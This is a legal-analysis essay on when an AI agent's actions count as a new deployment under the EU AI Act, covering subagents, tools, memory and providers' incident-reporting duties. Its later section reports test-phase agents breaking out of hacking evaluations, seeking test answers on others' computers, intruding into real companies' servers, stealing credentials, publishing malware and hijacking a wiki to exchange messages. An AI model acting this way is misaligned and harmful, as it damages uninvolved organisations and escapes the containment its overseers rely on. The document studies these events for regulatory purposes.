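# When an AI Agent's Action Counts as a New Deployment Under Regulation

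## How agents act at runtime and how product rules attach duties

An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through external tools, with little human approval in between. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test software, process invoices and screen job applicants. Laws on products and on AI, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, attach most of their duties to the moment when a company first supplies a system, a customer first uses it, or someone changes it so much that the law treats it as a new one. "New deployment" here means any such moment. Agents fit this scheme badly because they pick up many of the things that determine their behaviour, such as the tools for a task or the help of another company's model, only after that moment.

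### Between the request and the result

Most current agents are built around a large language model, which on its own only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around the model turns it into an agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available outside software tools, with a description of each. The model may reply with a finished answer or with a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for example a calendar and a date to look up. If the model names a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next step. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the program reaches a limit on time or cost, and a single request can take two rounds or several hundred.

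In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a guide to the EU rules that agent companies face, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five features that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks and orders them. It calls external tools, which they consider the critical difference from a language model on its own. It carries out intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one, though some agents ask before every action and others never do. It changes things outside itself, by sending emails, writing files or moving money. It checks the results of its actions and adjusts the plan. The ability to change things outside itself probably matters most to a regulator. If a chatbot drafts a bad rejection letter, a person still has to send it, but an agent may have sent it already.

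The list of tools can change. Some agents can search a directory of online services and connect to one, or write and run a few lines of code that contact a service not on the list. A tool can also be another AI model. The program that runs the loop handles a call to a rival company's language model in much the same way as a call to a calendar.

An agent can also start subagents, which are agent processes with their own instructions, tools and loop. The agent that assigns the work and combines the results is called the orchestrator. Subagents often see only their part of the task and may run on a different model from the orchestrator. The user typically reads the combined result but not the exchanges that produced it.

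An agent's behavior can also change through memory. Using a language model does not normally alter the model, but the surrounding program can save notes in a file or database and insert them into later prompts. The agent may then treat the same request differently in June than in January, even though nobody has retrained the model or edited the program. Nannini and colleagues read the AI Act's definition of an AI system as covering this kind of change, because it includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

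### Assess, declare, monitor, reassess

The AI Act takes its method from EU rules for physical products such as toys and lifts. The European Union's *Conformity assessment* guide for businesses outlines the process. A manufacturer must analyse a product's risks and make sure that it meets the applicable rules before placing it on the market. This conformity assessment takes place during design and production, and its results go into a technical file. The manufacturer may follow harmonised standards, which are voluntary technical specifications from the recognised European standards bodies. A product that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding rules. The manufacturer assesses some products alone, but for others an independent organisation, called a notified body, must take part. The manufacturer then declares that the product conforms and, where the rules require it, attaches the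 CE marking.

Under the AI Act, only high-risk AI systems go through this full procedure. These are safety-related products, or systems for uses that the Act lists as sensitive. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Under *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, the provider of an employment system assesses it through its own internal control, without an outside inspector at this stage.

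Duties continue after supply. Providers must run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to spot any need for correction. A system must also go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the current customer keeps using it. A substantial modification is a change outside the original assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. According to *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's site, a system modified in this way "should be considered to be a new AI system". Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance.

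The assessment describes the product on a particular day, monitoring detects problems in use, and reassessment covers changes too large for the original assessment. This works tolerably well for a lift, because a lift does not modify itself between inspections.

It also makes the first assessment very important, because every later change has to be compared with it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of that assessment. A broad scope means more work for the provider at the start and less reassessment for others down the chain, while a narrow scope has the opposite effect. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared.

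### Who carries the duties

Most duties fall on either the provider or the deployer. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines the provider as the person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not for payment. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A company that buys a recruitment tool is a deployer, and so is a public office that gets one for free.

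Agents usually involve a third party, because the firm that sells the agent has often built it on someone else's model. Nannini and colleagues describe the model and the agent as separate objects of regulation. The developer of a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, has one set of duties. The provider of the agent, which is an AI system, has another set, much heavier if the system is high-risk. The deployer has duties of its own. One company can be developer, provider and deployer at once, and a customer that changes a system or its purpose may become its provider.

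The AI Act has no legal category of "agent". In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* (July 2026), the European Commission says that people use the word for different kinds of things, and that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The ordinary rules then apply: the ban on harmful manipulation, the transparency rules for systems that interact with people, and the high-risk requirements if the agent falls in that class. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards designating it as a model with systemic risk, which places further duties on its developer. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage".

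Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left out the missing category because they wanted a definition that would survive changes in technology. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it operates in, the kinds of external action it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect. They also report that other legal scholars see the Act's assumptions as under strain, because it was written for distinct artefacts, stable risks and fixed roles. These views are compatible. The Act applies to agents because its definitions cover them, but classifying an agent as an AI system does not determine when it has become a different one.

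Official guidance on that point is still thin. The term "Agentic AI" appears in the 2026 amendment to the Act, but in a list of technology codes that assessment bodies use when applying for designation. CERRE noted in June 2026 that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, was preparing guidelines on high-risk classification, supply-chain responsibilities and substantial modification. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its future advice.

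### When the duties apply

The duties of general-purpose model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing shows that the Commission could not fine them for the first year. Its enforcement powers over them began on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported that national authorities also started to enforce the Act that day. By November, Uuk writes, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

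The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's researchers found that by October 2026 those bodies had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

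Under a transitional rule in the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For a private employer's hiring system supplied in 2026, whether the high-risk rules apply can therefore depend on what counts as a change.

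### One vacancy, four steps

A single example makes it possible to test the legal concepts against the same facts. A company licenses a general office agent from a vendor. The vendor's documentation includes a catalogue of the tools that the agent can use. Some time after 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules for hiring have begun to apply, a manager at the company asks the agent to fill a vacancy. There are 200 applicants. The agent then does the following:

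- (a) It uses a calendar tool from the documented catalogue to find times for interviews.
- (b) It finds a CV-scoring service that does not appear in the documentation, and connects to it.
- (c) It starts three subagents to rank the 200 applicants. One of them runs on another vendor's model.
- (d) It saves a preference in its memory, and the saved preference alters later rankings.

The manager asked for a result and did not specify any of these steps.

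The case is plausible. CERRE discusses a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees, some of whom work in human resources and use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. CERRE finds it unclear whether that use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. It then supposes that the assistant has agentic features, including tool use and planning, and notes that the system could contribute to high-risk purposes "even where no operator has explicitly deployed it for those purposes". CERRE asks for further guidance on who would be responsible.

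A purpose-built product would be easier to classify. Nannini and colleagues' inventory of nine kinds of agent includes a recruitment agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates and schedules interviews through a calendar, and they class it as high-risk. The office agent in the example does much the same things, but its vendor sold it for general office work. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later change with.

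Which of the four steps, if any, is a new deployment?

If none of them is, the safety evidence may no longer describe the system ranking the applicants. CERRE's example of a hypothetical hospital shows how this can happen even when every part has passed its own assessment. One AI system scores each patient's surgical risk, and a second, from a different vendor, uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patient data, within a plan it declared in advance, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward system may now receive scores outside the range on which its own vendor validated it. It may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it, and neither vendor has necessarily made a substantial modification.

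If all four steps count as new deployments, the duties become unworkable. Someone would have to stop the agent at the calendar, analyse the risks, update the technical file and repeat the assessment, then do the same for the scoring service, the subagents and the saved preference. The duties might also fall on the wrong party. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers of general-purpose systems into providers of high-risk ones, and a company that had licensed an assistant for office work would then have to carry out the same assessment as a firm that builds recruitment software.

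## Placing on the market and putting into service

The AI Act uses two terms for the introduction of an AI system, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". If starting a subagent counts as either, step (c) of the hiring example creates new duties, regardless of what the vendor did before it sold the office agent.

### Supply, first use and own use

Article 3, as published by the European Commission, defines three related terms. A company makes an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the market when it supplies it in the EU for others to distribute or use, as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Placing it on the market means making it available for the first time. Putting into service applies only to systems, not models, and means supplying a system either directly to the deployer for first use or for "own use". In both cases, the use must take place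 in the EU and match the system's intended purpose.

If a manufacturer sells a product to a distributor and the distributor sells it to a customer, both sales make the product available, but only the first places it on the market. The date of that first sale determines which rules the product has to meet. The European Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), a handbook on EU product rules, gives the example of a taximeter that a manufacturer sells to a distributor on 10 January. New requirements apply from 1 March, but the taximeter can still go into a taxi on 20 March because it was already on the market.

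In the same guide, supply means an offer or agreement between two or more people or organisations to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in a finished product. Sale, loan, hire and gift all count, even without a physical handover. An offer to make a product later does not count. For AI, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) add that the means of supply is irrelevant. A provider can supply a system as a download, inside a physical product, through the cloud or through an API, an interface that lets one program call another.

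Commercial activity means supplying products in a business context. A non-profit organisation can also do this, depending on how regularly it supplies products, what the products are and what it intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not usually count as commercial activity.

Own use is hard to classify for physical goods. Under the European Commission's guide, a manufacturer that makes a product for its own use does not place it on the market unless the relevant law covers own use. But in one of the guide's examples, PCs that a computer manufacturer gives to its employees do count as placed on the market. The AI Act largely avoids this difficulty because putting into service includes own use. The Commission's example is a public authority that uses a scoring system it built in-house to predict fraud among recipients of household allowances. Research and testing before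 release have their own exemption, and CERRE still treats when internal use becomes placing on the market as a question for guidance.

Neither the Blue Guide nor the Commission's AI guidelines bind a court. The law firm Noerr, in *EU's new Blue Guide*, criticises the Commission for stretching legal definitions beyond their wording and calling it interpretation. But the AI guidelines refer readers to the Blue Guide for these terms, so it is the natural place to look until the Court of Justice rules.

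### One system or thousands

A type of system is a design, such as version 4 of the office agent, and an instance is one running copy with its own task. A vendor may run thousands of instances at once and stop each when its task ends. The definitions of supply and first use don't specify whether they apply to types or instances.

The Blue Guide treats each unit of a physical product as reaching the market separately, and only once. If a manufacturer sells the 500th unit of a model after new rules take effect, that unit must meet them, even though the first 499 did not have to.

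It is not obvious what counts as a single product when software is placed on the market. In *Placing software on the market* (2025), a mailing-list exchange with Steffen Zimmermann of the engineering association VDMA, Tobie Langel read the Blue Guide as treating each download as the product, because the download is what one party supplies to the other. The Commission has since taken a different approach in its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of software and connected devices. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* dates that guidance to 27 July 2026. Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance* explains that a standalone program is placed on the market when its development is finished and the manufacturer first offers it in the EU. Every copy of that version counts as placed on the market at that time, even if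 a customer downloads it a year later. Builds that differ in components, configuration or enabled features, such as a basic and a pro edition, are different products.

The comparison is less useful for software that runs remotely. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that such software regularly falls outside that law, because users have to be able to operate a product on their own side. The AI Act treats remote access like any other form of supply. Most agents run remotely, so we need a separate account of what "first" means under the AI Act for a service that nobody downloads.

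The relevant moment could be when the vendor first offers the service in the EU, when each customer first gets access, or when each session starts. For placing on the market, the European Commission's guidelines favour the vendor's first offer. In their example, a biometric identification system from outside the EU is placed on the market when its provider first offers it in one or more member states, possibly through online access. Giving a new customer access is then a further instance of making the system available.

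That customer's first use may also count as putting the product into service, but it does not normally require new proof of compliance. Under the European Commission's guide, new proof is needed at that point only if nobody had placed the product on the market before, transport or storage could have affected it, or it works only after assembly, installation or some other manipulation. The session is the weakest of the three candidates for a new deployment. According to the guide, renting out the same product repeatedly does not place it on the market again.

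Other parts of the AI Act also fit the type better than the instance. Its definition of a recall covers a single AI system made available to "deployers", in the plural. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal went further. Van Eecke and Eastwood (2025) explain in *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* that the relief for existing high-risk systems depended on whether at least one unit had lawfully reached the EU market in time. They call this a significant divergence from the treatment of physical products such as electronics.

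### Does starting a subagent put a new system into service?

There is nevertheless a fairly simple argument that it does:

1. A subagent is an AI system.
2. Its first use begins when the orchestrator starts it.
3. That use is someone's own use, for the subagent's intended purpose.

Therefore, whoever is responsible for the orchestrator puts a new AI system into service every time it starts a subagent.

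Premise 1 is easy to defend if it means only that a subagent fits the definition. A subagent works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a ranking. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element of the definition, and a subagent has the same basic parts as any other agent. But fitting the definition does not settle how many systems there are. The office agent and its three subagents together also fit it, and so does each of a chatbot's thousand open conversations, though it would be strange to call those a thousand systems.

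A subagent may instead be a component of a larger system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give some support to this reading. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, they call for assessing complex and agentic systems as a whole.

Premise 2 is true of the instance. A subagent that ranks a third of the applicants runs only once, so any use of it is its first, even if the same version has run a million times. If first use were judged by instance, a provider of high-risk software would need a new conformity assessment whenever a server restarted.

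Someone who accepts the argument could reply that a subagent is a little like a product that works only after assembly, and unlike a restarted program, because the orchestrator writes new instructions for it and selects its tools. The instructions do little to support this reply, since they look like what the Act calls input data, which is data given to a system, from which it produces an output. A new set of tools supports it better, because under the Cyber Resilience Act guidance a difference in configuration or enabled features can make a different product. However, that guidance concerns variants that a manufacturer ships, not ones that software assembles during a task.

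The first part of Premise 3, that someone is responsible for the use, is certainly true. The European Commission explains a deployer's authority over a system as responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it is used. In the hiring example, the company has this responsibility, not the manager, because an employee who works under the company's control is not a deployer. The second part, that this is the company's *own* use, is less clear. The Commission reads "own use" as covering in-house development and deployment, and the company has only licensed an agent. If the vendor's product already contained everything in the subagent, then the vendor supplied the subagent too, and the company is just using it. The company is a developer only if asking an agent for a result is a way of having a system developed.

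The subagent's intended purpose is harder to identify. Under the Act, this is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A subagent has no such documents, only a prompt that the orchestrator wrote. TinyFish, an agent vendor, points out in its newsletter that another agent, not a person, defines each subagent's purpose, and that the Act has no mechanism for this kind of delegation.

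It seems too quick to conclude that a subagent has no intended purpose and that nobody can put it into service, because a company could then avoid the Act by documenting nothing. Giving the subagent the purpose of the agent that started it is more natural, but that makes it look like part of that agent again. CERRE sees a related problem in the rule that makes a company a provider when it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one. It calls the rule "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

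Another objection is that when an orchestrator starts a subagent, no legal person supplies anything to another. The two agents cannot make an agreement, and both may be running on the same servers for the same customer. This seems decisive against treating the start of a subagent as placing on the market. It is a much weaker objection to treating it as putting into service, because a public authority that builds and uses its own scoring system has no second party either. The Act uses the word "supply" even in that case, so there it must include supplying oneself.

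The argument fails for ordinary subagents, mainly because it uses "AI system" in two senses. In premise 2, the term has to mean a running copy, but the duties that are supposed to follow, such as technical documentation and a conformity assessment, make sense only for a design. The argument is more likely to succeed if the subagent's design is itself new.

### A copy, another vendor's model and a published agent

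Suppose first that a subagent is a copy of the office agent, with the same model, program and tools, and that its instructions cover a third of the applicants. The copy is like another installation of a program. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that multiple installations of one version count as a single placing on the market under that law. Even if each unit counted separately, as with physical goods, the copy would not be a new placing, because nobody has transferred it to anyone. Starting the copy is just using the office agent. Whether the vendor sold that agent for ranking applicants is a separate question.

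One of the three subagents in the hiring example runs on another vendor's model. If that vendor offers the subagent online as a finished agent and the orchestrator calls it, the vendor placed it on the market when first offering it in the EU, so the call is a use of an existing system. The same is true of the CV-scoring service in step (b) if its provider already offers it in the EU.

Alternatively, the orchestrator may call the bare model and add the instructions, tools and loop itself. The model's developer has already placed the model on the market, but an agent built on a model is regulated separately from it, and perhaps nobody has supplied this agent before. There is therefore a reasonable argument that this is a new putting into service. The company would probably be the provider, on the theory that it had the agent developed and then used it in-house. The result would still be strange,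 since the company would have to complete a conformity assessment before first using a hiring system that may exist for four minutes.

If the vendor's documentation for the office agent listed the second model as an option, the combination was arguably part of the original product. If not, it seems more sensible to ask whether the office agent has changed than to count a second system.

In the third variant, the manager asks the office agent to share its screening method with other employers. The office agent writes a new agent that ranks job applicants and publishes it in an online directory under the company's account, with a description of what it does. Recruiters at firms with no connection to the company start using it.

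This is the strongest case for a new supply because most of the earlier objections no longer apply. The listing now offers separate parties a right to use a finished product, and it makes no difference that the product is free or that they reach it online. The new agent keeps running after the task that produced it has ended, so it is hard to describe as a component of the office agent. The supply is also the first, whether counted by version or by copy, because neither this version nor any copy of it was on the market the day before. The definition of placing on the market does not mention intended purpose, so a purpose written by software may make the new agent harder to classify but does not prevent the supply.

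The supply must also be part of a commercial activity, which is likely for a company that regularly publishes agents and unlikely for a hobbyist whose agent once publishes a free tool. Finally, it must reach the EU market. Under the European Commission's guide, an online offer has to target people in the EU, for instance by using EU languages and accepting their payments, and not just appear on a website they can open.

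Only a person or an organisation can be a provider, so the office agent cannot be the provider of the new agent. The company is the best candidate, because it had its own software develop the new agent and its name is on the listing. The definition of a provider does not require anyone at the company to have read or understood the code. The Blue Guide's treatment of subcontracting supports this result, since a manufacturer that subcontracts the work must keep overall control and cannot pass its responsibilities to the subcontractor. It would be odd if a company could avoid those responsibilities by delegating to software instead.

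The office agent's vendor has a weaker connection because it made the tool that wrote the new agent but did not offer the new agent to anyone or put its own name on it. The directory may be a distributor, meaning someone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes a system available.

The company's position would be less certain if nobody had asked for the new agent and the office agent had published it unprompted. One could then dispute whether the company "had" the agent developed, or whether it made an offer. Still, if the listing carries the company's name, deciding that the company is not the provider would leave a system with users and no provider.

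An agent published under nobody's name would leave a gap, because no one would meet every condition in the Act's definition of a provider. The Act's bans on practices such as social scoring may reach further. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* argues that they apply to any entity that places a prohibited system on the market, even one that does not meet that definition. An applicant-ranking agent is normally high-risk, not prohibited, so that reading would not give it a provider.

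## Agents that act outside a test or internal use

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed cases in which agents they were still testing or training had acted on outside organisations' systems. Unlike the users of an agent published online, even anonymously, these organisations had not chosen to use an agent, and nobody had offered them one. Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a system is supplied, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied at all.

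### What the companies disclosed

The fullest account is of an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was measuring in July 2026 how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the agents searched other companies' computers for the test's answers. On 9 July, one of them took control of an application owned by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

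Two models took part in the incident. The main one was a research prototype. OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first statement that it had never intended to release this model and had since deactivated it. It also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes as OpenAI's flagship. Sol agents copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

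OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it continued after identifying the target as real in its reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It had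 managed to reach two of them by then, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Google followed on 18 September, saying that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Two earlier OpenAI cases became public late. In May, OpenAI agents reached RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, outside security researchers revealed this in September and accused the agents of trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the accusation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. In the spring, OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this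 only after Reuters reported it.

### Is an intrusion a supply?

If "supply" has its ordinary meaning, an unreleased model almost certainly does not enter the market when it acts on a stranger's system. Nobody offered Hugging Face OpenAI's prototype or any right to use it. Similarly, if a crane on a test site falls onto the house next door, its manufacturer may owe the neighbour compensation without having supplied the crane to them.

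Whether OpenAI put the system into service is harder to decide, because a company's own use can count. Once OpenAI had connected the prototype to tools and a loop that let it act, the company was running its own AI system. However, that use would also have to match the system's intended purpose, and it is hard to argue that an agent's intended purpose is to be tested.

The answer may differ if a developer's staff rely on an unreleased agent for everyday work, such as writing the company's software. That looks like own use, even though the agent has no customers. The developer would have few duties for the system itself unless the work was in a high-risk category such as hiring.

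The intrusion does not determine whether the agent's action counts as a new deployment in either case. It changes who suffers the consequences of a test, but it does not make those people customers or deployers.

### The exemptions for testing, research and internal use

The Act also exempts much development work, and CERRE explains how the exemptions fit together. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, but not "testing in real-world conditions". Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that someone develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A company would struggle to use that exemption for a model it hopes to sell. OpenAI's prototype fits it better, although it is debatable whether research that feeds into a company's later products is solely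 scientific.

Under Article 3(57), testing in real-world conditions is a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the rules. Article 60 allows providers of high-risk systems to run such tests before supplying the systems, under conditions that include a testing plan, registration, oversight by the authorities and the informed consent of the people involved. A test that meets the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. CERRE finds no equivalent route for general-purpose models.

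MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and lawyers were debating in September how this applies to a test that was supposed to stay contained. Such a test arguably takes place in real-world conditions as soon as it reaches a real company. Hugging Face's servers are real, and OpenAI's intention to keep its agents isolated did not make the people whose data is on those servers any safer. If the exemption depended on the developer's plan, a company that isolated its agents carelessly would keep it as easily as a careful one.

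On the text alone, however, an escaped test is probably still a laboratory test that went wrong. The definition describes a provider deliberately taking a system outside the laboratory to gather data there. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to keep their tests contained, and Anthropic told its models in the prompts that they had no internet access. Breaking into a stranger's database is also not the intended purpose of these systems.

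Even if the first argument succeeded, losing an exemption would not by itself bring a model within the Act. The Act covers systems that are on the market or in service and models that are on the market, so someone would still have to show that one of these conditions was met.

One could argue from Article 3(57) that real-world testing counts as supply or first use when the provider breaks the conditions, because the article exempts testing only when the provider meets them. But this reads a lot into a definition that covers systems, not models. It would also treat every badly isolated test as a product launch.

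Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, covers internal use. According to CERRE, a company that uses its own general-purpose model for purely internal processes does not take on the duties of a model provider, as long as those processes are not essential for a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Each condition leaves room for dispute. CERRE gives the example of a back-office model that gradually comes to underpin a service for customers, although the company never supplies the model to anyone.

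The relief would not help the employer in the hiring example much, because it concerns the duties attached to models and the office agent is a system. Ranking 200 applicants would also affect their rights, whether the agent was a model or a system.

More importantly for the 2026 incidents, the relief does not cover models with systemic risk, the class that contains the most capable models. A prototype comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol very likely belongs in that class.

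### When a model's duties begin

The European Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. On the Commission's account, this duty applies whether or not an intrusion by an agent counts as supply.

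This reading fits the purpose of the duties. A developer can lose control of a model long before selling it, as OpenAI did, and a duty to assess that risk would come too late if it began at release. Recital 97 also gives the reading some support, because it denies internal-use relief to models with systemic risk. That would be strange if their developers had no duties before the first sale.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more doubtful. He told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing on the market and putting into service, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". One difficulty is that the AI Office's remedies don't affect a model that has no customers. The office can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. OpenAI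 had already shut its prototype down, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider can always say it has shut a model down and now uses a different one.

Supporters of Gori's view can also reply that the relief in recital 97 may concern models that are already on the market and that their developer also uses in-house. If so, denying that relief to the most capable models leaves their existing duties in place but creates no duties before a model is supplied. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot extend the scope of the law by itself.

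The two readings may not differ much in practice for a model that eventually reaches customers, because its provider has to account for the risks on release and will include evidence from training. The difference matters for a model that never reaches customers, such as OpenAI's prototype. Here the text seems to favour Gori's reading, while the purpose of the duties favours the Commission's, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

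The Commission could avoid the question by starting from models that are already on the market. A prototype's behavior in July may be good evidence about a public model trained in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the voluntary Code of Practice for providers of general-purpose models. Soares reports that the code commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when the risks are no longer acceptable. Pandit suggests checking whether the companies have kept these commitments, and thinks regulators should say what they could demand, such as limits on internet access until a problem is fixed.

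### Which incidents a provider must report

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Article 73 sets a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems. Draft guidance on that rule from the European Commission (2025) expressly excludes the duty for models.

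The Act's definition of a serious incident sets a high threshold. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in that takes over servers and exposes private data could plausibly meet the third or fourth condition. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

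Sol's involvement is one fact that could separate the two. Article 2(8) covers testing only before a model is supplied, so it is hard to apply to one that the public can already use. OpenAI might reply that Sol with weaker safeguards was a different product, but OpenAI still had duties for the underlying model. If the next incident involves only a prototype that its developer never releases, there may be no model on the market to which the reporting duty applies.

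Küsters reads the Act more narrowly in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, arguing that Article 2(8) exempts testing before supply and that the reporting duty relates to market access. If that is right, OpenAI did not have to report what its prototype did, however much damage it caused.

With the German wiki, the question is instead whether the harm was serious enough to report. On 7 September The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* said a Commission spokesman had confirmed that OpenAI reported the episode but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it, but the spokesman's confirmation is the better evidence. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026), who writes for a training company, doubts that the Act required a report, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept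 running and a disused wiki full of messages is far from serious property damage. Hennis adds that the Code of Practice also directs its signatories to consider "near misses", a category the Act does not have, when they reassess risks.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems by 18 September. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv and Soares both treat the missing report as required by the Act. They may be right, but neither shows which of the four kinds of harm occurred, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the incident probably falls below the threshold. If the researchers are right, there was an attempted attack, and whether it meets the threshold depends on what it led to.

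Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, but the report on the wiki weakens that inference, because the wiki looks like the less serious of the two cases. It is more troubling that outsiders discovered the RubyGems activity. A provider decides for itself whether an incident is serious, and unless someone else notices the incident, the AI Office may have nothing to check that decision against.

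### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The office can demand documents, ask for access to models and evaluate them. A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Stan reported that the unit in charge had 36 staff.

It used the mildest of these powers first, sending its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded the industry of the stronger powers, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

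*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The first requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Because these questions are about general practices, a company can answer them without conceding that the Act applies to its prototypes.

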